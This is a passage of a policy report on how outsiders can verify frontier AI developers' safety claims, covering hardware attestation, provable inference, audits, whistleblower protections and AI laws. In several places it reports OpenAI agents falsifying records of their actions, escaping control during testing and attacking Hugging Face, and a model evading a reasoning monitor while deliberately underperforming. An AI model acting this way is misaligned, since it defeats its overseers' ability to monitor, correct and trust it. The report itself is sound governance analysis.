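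The basic hardware is already on sale, including Nvidia's data-centre chips, which have offered attestation since the H100. Cloud companies mainly use it to protect customers' data from other people. In a compliance audit, however, the party under suspicion is the machine's owner, who has physical access to it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they tapped the connection to the memory and recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign false statements. Attestation is therefore ready for use in catching mistakes like the eleven-month classifier gap, provided the gap is in software that the auditor has specified, but it is much less ready for use in catching determined fraud.

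### Proofs about answers and training runs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. An auditor could also use them to check that customers had received the tested version, which would have been useful in the dispute over Google's Deep Think.

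Proving a model's answers still takes too much computing for everyday use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. If that means a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in a hundred would add 70% to 95% to the computing needed to run the model. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5%, which a company might accept if the auditor chose which answers to prove at random after the model had given them. The proof would cover the model that gave the answer, but not a separate filter unless the developer extended the proof to include it.

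Training is the stage with the least evidence, and the proposals for checking it are older and further from use. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could verify rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on, and the company would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, ask the company to match each stored hash to a declared run, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the transcript was genuine. Someone would also have to track who owned the chips.

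Sampling makes this more practical. If an undeclared run has left traces on 1% of a company's chips, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing it. With dated entries, the same method could show whether a company had continued a run during a promised pause. It could also confirm claims such as OpenAI's stated restart date of 28 August 2026.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check a training transcript, so that a developer can prove which data produced a set of weights. One method relies on the tendency of a model to fit data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a company claims that a batch of data came just before a certain checkpoint, the model saved there should do slightly better on that batch than on comparable data it hasn't seen. The developer also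 commits in advance to the random choices made in training, which makes it harder to invent a false history later. In experiments, the checks caught a wide range of attempted forgeries.

Those experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models. Reinforcement learning would also need longer and more complicated transcripts, because the model generates much of its own training material by acting. Repeating a segment of training often gives slightly different weights, so the inspector must decide how much difference to tolerate. Shavit's scheme also depends on logging in the chips and a register of their owners, which governments or manufacturers would have to set up. No frontier developer is publicly known to use either method to prove when it trained a model. For now, an auditor who wants to date a training run has to rely on ordinary logs, electricity and computing records,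 and the people who were there.

### Auditing rules that the company wrote

Even if compliance audits can work, there are reasons to doubt that they are worth doing. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules", and confirming that a company followed a weak rule shows very little about safety. The company may even benefit, since the public is likely to remember that it passed an audit but not what the audit covered. Worse, a company that expects an audit has a reason to promise less. Anthropic cited the pressure created by its own commitments as one reason for dropping its promise to pause, and an outside auditor would presumably add to that pressure.

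Even when a company's rules are weak, an auditor can check whether its factual statements are true. Microsoft denied that its test in India had used an OpenAI model, and later had to correct itself. Google said that it had run additional safety evaluations on its updated Deep Think before launch. An auditor could have checked either statement against dated records without judging what the companies should have promised. METR's comparison of the two versions of Anthropic's August report is the best example so far. Although Anthropic had written the threshold itself, METR could still show that the public account was more reassuring than the private evidence supported.

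The reply is convincing about honesty but doesn't answer the point about safety. If a company promises only to consider its safeguards before release, an auditor can confirm that it did so without anyone being safer. Auditors can reduce the risk of false reassurance by printing the exact rule beside the finding and listing every change to the rule during the audit period. Readers could then see whether the rule was easy to meet or had been weakened shortly before the audit.

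To do more than check a company against its own rules, an auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes such standards in its definition of auditing, but developers and governments have not agreed on one for most of the safeguards this report covers. The minimum standards due under the White House Accord on 31 January 2027 will be internal, so the first auditors hired under it may still be checking companies against their own rules.

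## Whistleblower channels

An auditor has to know which records to ask for, and the company's own staff are usually best placed to say. At the fictional company with the cyberattack filter, the engineers who ran the filter knew on 18 March, when the preview opened, that it was blocking nothing. A colleague might know that a team had skipped a test, or that a manager had approved the release a week late and backdated the memo. A company is unlikely to mention any of this in its system card. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that employees are often the first, and potentially the only, people who can spot safety shortcuts.

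An employee who finds something wrong can report it inside the company, to a regulator or to the public. Colleagues may be able to fix the problem the same day, but outsiders may never hear of it. A regulator may be able to demand the records, though it often has to keep them secret. Going public pressures the company to answer, but it is the riskiest choice for the employee.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

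In 2024 the main obstacle to speaking out at OpenAI was a non-disparagement agreement. The company had asked staff to sign it and had tied it to their shares, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke about Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

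Non-disparagement agreements are a particular problem for anyone checking dates. A former employee bound by one might not dare to say that the tests finished after the launch, because that statement, though factual, is also a criticism.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from acts that were not yet illegal.

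Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI, but people who say they can't speak freely can't reasonably be expected to prove it with confidential examples. Jacob Hilton, a signatory, credited OpenAI for changing its agreements but said that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

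That year, whistleblowers also complained that OpenAI had barred its staff from talking to regulators, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. OpenAI now says employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the California Attorney General.

### Anthropic's reporting policy

Anthropic has a channel specifically for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published the rules for it in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish such rules, described them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). On 24 March 2026, Anthropic posted revised rules that it had released to staff in February. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The July version of Anthropic's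 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company now promises people who report.

| | Rules published in December 2025 | Rules by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and testing organisations | Staff, who can also make informal inquiries |
| How | Anonymously, through NAVEX, an outside platform | Anonymously or by name, through more channels |
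| Who receives the report | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer |
| If the report concerns the officer | Anthropic's president | At least one recipient is a member of the board |
| Retaliation | Anthropic regards internal reports as legally protected | Anthropic promises to protect people who report |

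An Anthropic employee who learns that a test promised before a release was finished only afterwards can report this anonymously. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document the report and the findings. The policy sets no specific deadlines for these steps.

The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It hears sooner only if Anthropic finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk. In 2024 Anthropic judged that all four lapses it had found in its first year posed minimal risk, so under today's rules the board might not hear about similar lapses for up to three months. Anthropic may tell the public about a serious violation, but has not promised to.

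Even if an outside platform hides a whistleblower's name, the details in the report may identify them. If only three people knew when the test finished, management can guess which of them reported it.

#### Reports about the officer who runs the policy

The December rules sent reports by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), who also helps approve training and release. An employee who reported a backdated approval might therefore have sent the evidence to the person who signed it. If she realised this, her report would have gone instead to the president, who is also part of management.

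The 2026 rules are clearly better, because an employee who distrusts the officer can choose someone else without first accusing the officer of anything. But three problems remain:

- The guarantee that a director will receive the report applies only if it "concerns the conduct of the RSO". A skipped test may not look like the officer's conduct to an engineer who doesn't know who agreed to skip it.
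- The chief executive approves Risk Reports together with the officer, and the policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.
- The director who receives the report doesn't have to come from outside management.

Anthropic could solve most of this by sending every report about an approval to a non-executive director. That might be too much for complaints about minor paperwork, but a company that approves a few major models a year should not receive many such reports.

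Anthropic also promises to share each final Risk Report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees. This may do as much for accountability, because misleading the public is riskier when so many people have seen the evidence. If Anthropic kept this promise in August, at least 200 people could see that the public version was more reassuring than the private one about how much AI had sped up the company's research.

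#### Whether employees use the channel

AIWI notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system. AIWI also suggests that companies publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how often people suffer retaliation. These figures would be useful but hard to interpret, because a year without reports could mean that Anthropic had followed its policy or that nobody trusted the channel.

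Employees have some reason to distrust internal channels. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, which runs a large whistleblower programme for financial misconduct. In 75% of the programme's successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported inside the company, but people who had done so accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who reported internally first. They probably don't, so the true ratio could be quite different. It would still be surprising if reporting internally first made no difference, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

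### OpenAI's and Google's channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), dated October, let employees take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI had introduced in April 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. It also encourages staff to report behaviour even if they aren't sure it counts as misconduct. This helps with questions of timing, since an engineer may notice that a monitor was off without knowing whether the framework required it to be on.

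AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI and a group of experts had evaluated the 2024 version and given OpenAI their findings, so AIWI knew both versions well but was partly praising changes it had asked for. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the update could pressure other companies to follow.

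OpenAI asks contractors to report to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A contractor who found that OpenAI's staff had switched off a safeguard could report directly to OpenAI. But a red-teamer whose own firm had cut a test short would be expected to tell that firm first, and the firm might not want OpenAI to know.

Google's channel is much harder to judge. In December 2025, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one. Outsiders can't see who would investigate a complaint that Google had tested a model late, or whether that person had approved the release. Google may well have a good internal policy that its employees know and trust.

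In its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about what employees can report. Its list includes violations of the company's safety framework, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. A false public statement that a safeguard was in place before release would belong in the last category, even if the company had broken no rule about the safeguard. Google could usefully publish its answer about this category along with its whistleblowing policy.

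### Legal protection

An internal policy is a promise by the employer, and an employee may need protection from that employer. Existing laws differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

#### SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so an employee who reports that a required safeguard was late is reporting a possible violation of law.

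Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, even if she turns out to be wrong. In February 2026, for example, an OpenAI employee who thought that GPT-5.3-Codex needed further safeguards before large-scale internal use could have relied on this standard. The text of OpenAI's framework reasonably supported her view, even if OpenAI's own reading was correct.

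The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act protects any employee who reports a violation of it. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is unclear whether this group includes most people who work on safety and security or only a few specialists.

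Large developers must also give these risk staff an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. If a report accused Anthropic's chief executive, for example, the company would not share it with the chief executive in the quarterly updates.

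The channel accepts any report made in good faith, but the Act protects employees from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the Act if her employer punishes her.

A whistleblower who has a claim and sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her even without the report. The $10,000 fine for retaliation is trivial for these companies, but a lawsuit could cost them far more.

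SB 53 has two large gaps in its whistleblower protections. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from those protections, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models. California also enforces Anthropic's separate compliance framework rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who reports a breach of only that policy may have only the company's promise to protect her. The Act would still help if the company had also made a materially false statement about how it managed catastrophic risk, which the Act prohibits separately.

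#### Europe and Congress

At the end of November 2025 the European Commission opened an online whistleblower channel to its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can send documents anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets the office ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are. This helps because a first report about when safeguards were put in place will usually leave out a date or version number that the investigator needs.

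The Commission opened the tool about eight months before the matching legal protection for whistleblowers was due to start on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that anyone who used it before then would be exposed to retaliation. Even now, it is doubtful how much European law would help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

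The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). A year later it was still in committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the best chance of a vote. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of the protections. None of these proposals was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

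| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Protection due from August 2026 | Bill |
| Contractors | Not protected | Can use the tool | Protected |
| A late safeguard is reportable if | The published framework required it earlier, or, for risk staff, the danger is catastrophic | The delay breaks the AI Act | The company failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", broke federal law, or left AI technology open to theft |
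| Outside recipient | Attorney General or a federal authority | AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

Employees would be better off with both SB 53 and the federal bill. The federal bill would protect more reports of danger, because it lacks SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also provide for reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. But it would do less for employees who report that a company broke its promises. For example, backdating an approval for a harmless model would not break federal law or meet the bill's standard for danger, whereas under SB 53 it could violate the company's framework.

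SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to authorities and within the company, but not to journalists.

### What insiders have disclosed about timing

Kokotajlo's report of Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is still the clearest known disclosure about the order of events. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, crediting a former employee's report and press scrutiny with making Microsoft reverse its denial. Kokotajlo had only heard about the test from others, so the proof came from Microsoft's confirmation. His report was valuable because it was specific enough for Microsoft to check, but it came about two years after the test, too late to protect anyone.

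Insiders and testers were also the sources for disputed newspaper reports in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests. Without these sources, outsiders would have known little about how long the tests took.

The best-known cases of 2026 are less informative about dates. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rules on the burden of proof might not have helped her, because a chatbot's danger to children is probably not a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

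In September, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). A senior colleague publicly agreed. Their statements are evidence of what some staff believe about AI in general, not of whether Anthropic was late with any safeguard. A month later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing.

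Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources in November. If staff think a model is too dangerous to release and the company is holding it back, the check before release may be working. But that leaves the question of what protects the company's systems, and everyone else's, while staff test or use the model internally. An employee could help answer it by disclosing which models were in use, since when, and with what monitoring.

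### What a report can establish

A good report gives an investigator a date, a model version and the name of a record to request. For example, an engineer might say that the filter for version 2 did not start blocking requests until 23 March and that its change log shows this. The Attorney General or an auditor could then ask for that log before anyone deleted it. If the company had published hashes of its records, the engineer could also provide the settings file and its secret random number. The investigator could then confirm that it was the file the company had committed to on 17 March, without having to trust the engineer or the company.

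Most employees will know only part of what safeguards were in place. Someone who sees that a filter was off may not know that a second filter was covering the same requests, or that the model on that server was a test copy. Staff can also miss real failures, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, so an absence of reports is very weak evidence that the safeguards were in place.

Secrecy limits what the public learns from whistleblowers' reports, even accurate ones. A test report or monitoring log may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, so companies have good reason to forbid staff from publishing it. SB 53 lets employees take such evidence to the Attorney General despite a confidentiality agreement, but exempts their reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each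 year. Readers may learn that several employees reported violations, but probably not which company released which model too early.

The hardest case is conduct that is unsafe but lawful. Suppose someone at OpenAI had disagreed when the on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026, and had warned the government. To rely on SB 53, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that OpenAI was breaking its framework or, if she was one of the risk staff, that the test could contribute to a catastrophe. The framework was ambiguous about whether such tests counted as internal deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face that followed caused far less than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under Grassley's bill, she could have argued that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger, which is much closer to her concern.

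## Laws, regulators and penalties

Unlike testers and hired auditors, regulators can order a company to hand over dated records and take it to court if it refuses. But a court can only penalise a company for breaking a legal duty, and American and European laws on frontier AI rarely require a particular safeguard to be in place before training, internal use or release. They mostly require companies to write safety rules, follow them and report the results.

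### What California requires before each gate

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the Act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

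The company must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The Act doesn't require a similar review before training continues, although its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development. It also doesn't specify which safeguards a company needs, so a company that promised in its framework only to discuss its safeguards before release could comply by discussing them.

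The Act is stricter about publication. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. It must also give the model's release date, but it need not say when the tests ended or when the safeguards started working, which an outsider also needs to know.

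#### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. For the fictional company that gave 500 customers a preview on 18 March, the report would therefore have been due that day, not at the public launch a week later. Changing its definition of "release" on 20 March could not move the legal deadline. The company could reply that the preview was mainly an evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if the customers were using the model for their own work.

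The same definition would have made it difficult for Google to excuse a missing model card by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but Google released that model before the Act took effect. Google updated Deep Think in February 2026, when the Act was in force, but the duty to publish a new report applies only to a "substantially modified" model. Each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so Google has considerable room to argue that it owed no report.

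A company can also change its framework shortly before a release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. The fictional company would have had until 19 April, nearly four weeks after the launch, to explain its edit.

#### What the state learns about internal use

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If staff begin using a model in January, the state might first read about it in April. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might never see them.

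Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the definition of a critical safety incident covers some kinds of incident only if they cause harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

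The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it could still qualify as an incident if a model deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their actions during a test of hacking, not deception, so their behaviour may meet the first condition. OpenAI makes the first judgement on whether it meets the second. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

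Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. They also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. It also barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have given New York a legal safety standard that companies had not written themselves.

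Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the Act close to California's law, and it now relies, as California's does, on frameworks that companies write themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

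Unlike California, New York will have a specialised regulator. The law firm Davis Polk says a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and share enforcement with the Attorney General. The department also has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could perhaps use this power to specify what a report must contain, such as the date of each test, without an amendment to the Act.

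#### The European Code of Practice

As written, the EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet this threshold, which can happen before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft.

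Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This promise covers training, internal use and release, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

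A signatory to the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, by the time it puts the model on the European market. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report straight away. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had until 15 April 2025, and it published its model card a day later. However, the Code's deadline is for the report to the AI Office, and the public is entitled to a summary at most.

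Companies also have to keep the Model Report up to date. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and sooner if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. At the six-month review, it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work, but many customers may keep using the old model.

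Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or order against a frontier developer was publicly known by early December, but four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it could have requested documents without announcing it.

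The Act is weaker on models that are used only inside a company. Its recitals, which courts use to interpret it, exclude purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a research prototype until the prototype attacks someone and so affects their rights.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
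|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Training | No specific duty | No specific duty | Notify the Commission; under the Code, continue only if the risk is acceptable |
| Internal use | Framework must cover extensive use; summaries to the state | Framework, as in California | Under the Code, use only if the risk is acceptable; purely internal models may be outside the Act |
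| Release | Public report, at release or before | Public report, as in California | Model Report to the AI Office, at most 15 business days late |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
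| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Approval before launch in China

None of these laws requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model, but China requires it for many public AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officially this is only a filing, but in practice officials test the service and can delay its launch.

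Approval of this kind is much better evidence about the order of events at release. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, so anyone can check whether a service was registered before it launched. The company also can't decide that the rule doesn't apply or replace it with a weaker one, as it can where the law only requires it to follow a framework it wrote.

But the test behind the approval is limited. Under a national standard, companies check their services against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a service must refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. Much of the test concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. A model could pass without anyone measuring whether it can break into a well-defended network. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the rules would not have applied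 to a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The public doesn't learn much about the safeguards from official approval either. In China, for example, the state reviews services before launch, but companies rarely publish safety results.

### Two documents at each company

SB 53 requires a company to follow "its own frontier AI framework", but lets the company decide which document that is. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document to meet legal requirements and a fuller voluntary one.

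Anthropic's legally required document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its voluntary one is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls this a "dual-track system" and predicts that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The Act's duty to justify material changes also applies only to that framework, so it did not cover Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause, which was in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

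OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, four months after California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI designates it as its framework under that law and as a public summary of the one it keeps for the European Code. The company gives a reasonable explanation for keeping a separate Preparedness Framework. That document is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so OpenAI wants to be free to use different definitions there, cover models below the legal computing thresholds, and make promises that go beyond the law. Companies would presumably make fewer such promises if all of them were legally binding.

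The difference matters most before release. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such promise. In it, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a model within acceptable limits may be approved for continued development and internal use. The document covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers risks from models used internally only "in some cases".

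A court might still read the two documents together, since OpenAI writes that both describe its practices. It also refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for who approves a deployment. But OpenAI could argue that California can enforce only the document it named. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was based on the Preparedness Framework, would therefore be harder to bring under SB 53 today.

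### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow even its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework describes risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI hasn't worked out tiers for it. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no risk tiers.

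OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI had published evaluations of all three releases under the Preparedness Framework.

For cyberattacks, this is a fairly good answer. Tier 3 and the Critical threshold have almost the same description, so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can work out the tier. The same is true of biological and chemical weapons, where Tier 2 closely matches High. Readers therefore lost very little information when OpenAI left out the tier numbers for these two categories.

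No such translation exists for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement, which overlaps with this risk, but it doesn't rate models on their general ability to escape human control. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a Tier 2 model is broadly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without being detected, a monitor that read its reasoning missed most of its deliberate mistakes. That doesn't establish that Astra belongs in Tier 2, because the behaviour came from an instruction in one kind of test, but it does make the lack of a loss-of-control tier for Astra a substantive omission.

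OpenAI's wording left it some discretion. The company promised to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and said it would publish "details" of its assessments at launch, but did not specifically promise to include the tiers.

But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it had a result for loss of control, and SB 53 requires a summary of such results by the day of release. If it didn't, it seems to have skipped a step in its own framework, which SB 53 separately prohibits. OpenAI could avoid both conclusions by showing that it had recorded why a tier was not practicable for Astra. A regulator could ask for that record and check whether it is dated before 3 September.

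### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit is mainly about OpenAI's conduct during training and testing, before release, the stage that SB 53 covers least.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with its models. The state says OpenAI nevertheless assured the public that it kept these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had already escaped.

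According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

This figure shows what a regulator can add to the other checks, since none of the system cards, outside tests or voluntary inquiries had given the public a comparable count. But the number is crude, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company might each count as one loss of control. OpenAI also might not have finished investigating the incidents it hadn't announced. The public would need the date and severity of each incident to judge whether OpenAI concealed anything serious.

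#### The state's legal claims

In the caption, the state cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. It did not file the case as an action for SB 53 penalties, but SB 53 could still be relevant because California courts let a plaintiff use a violation of another law to prove an unlawful practice.

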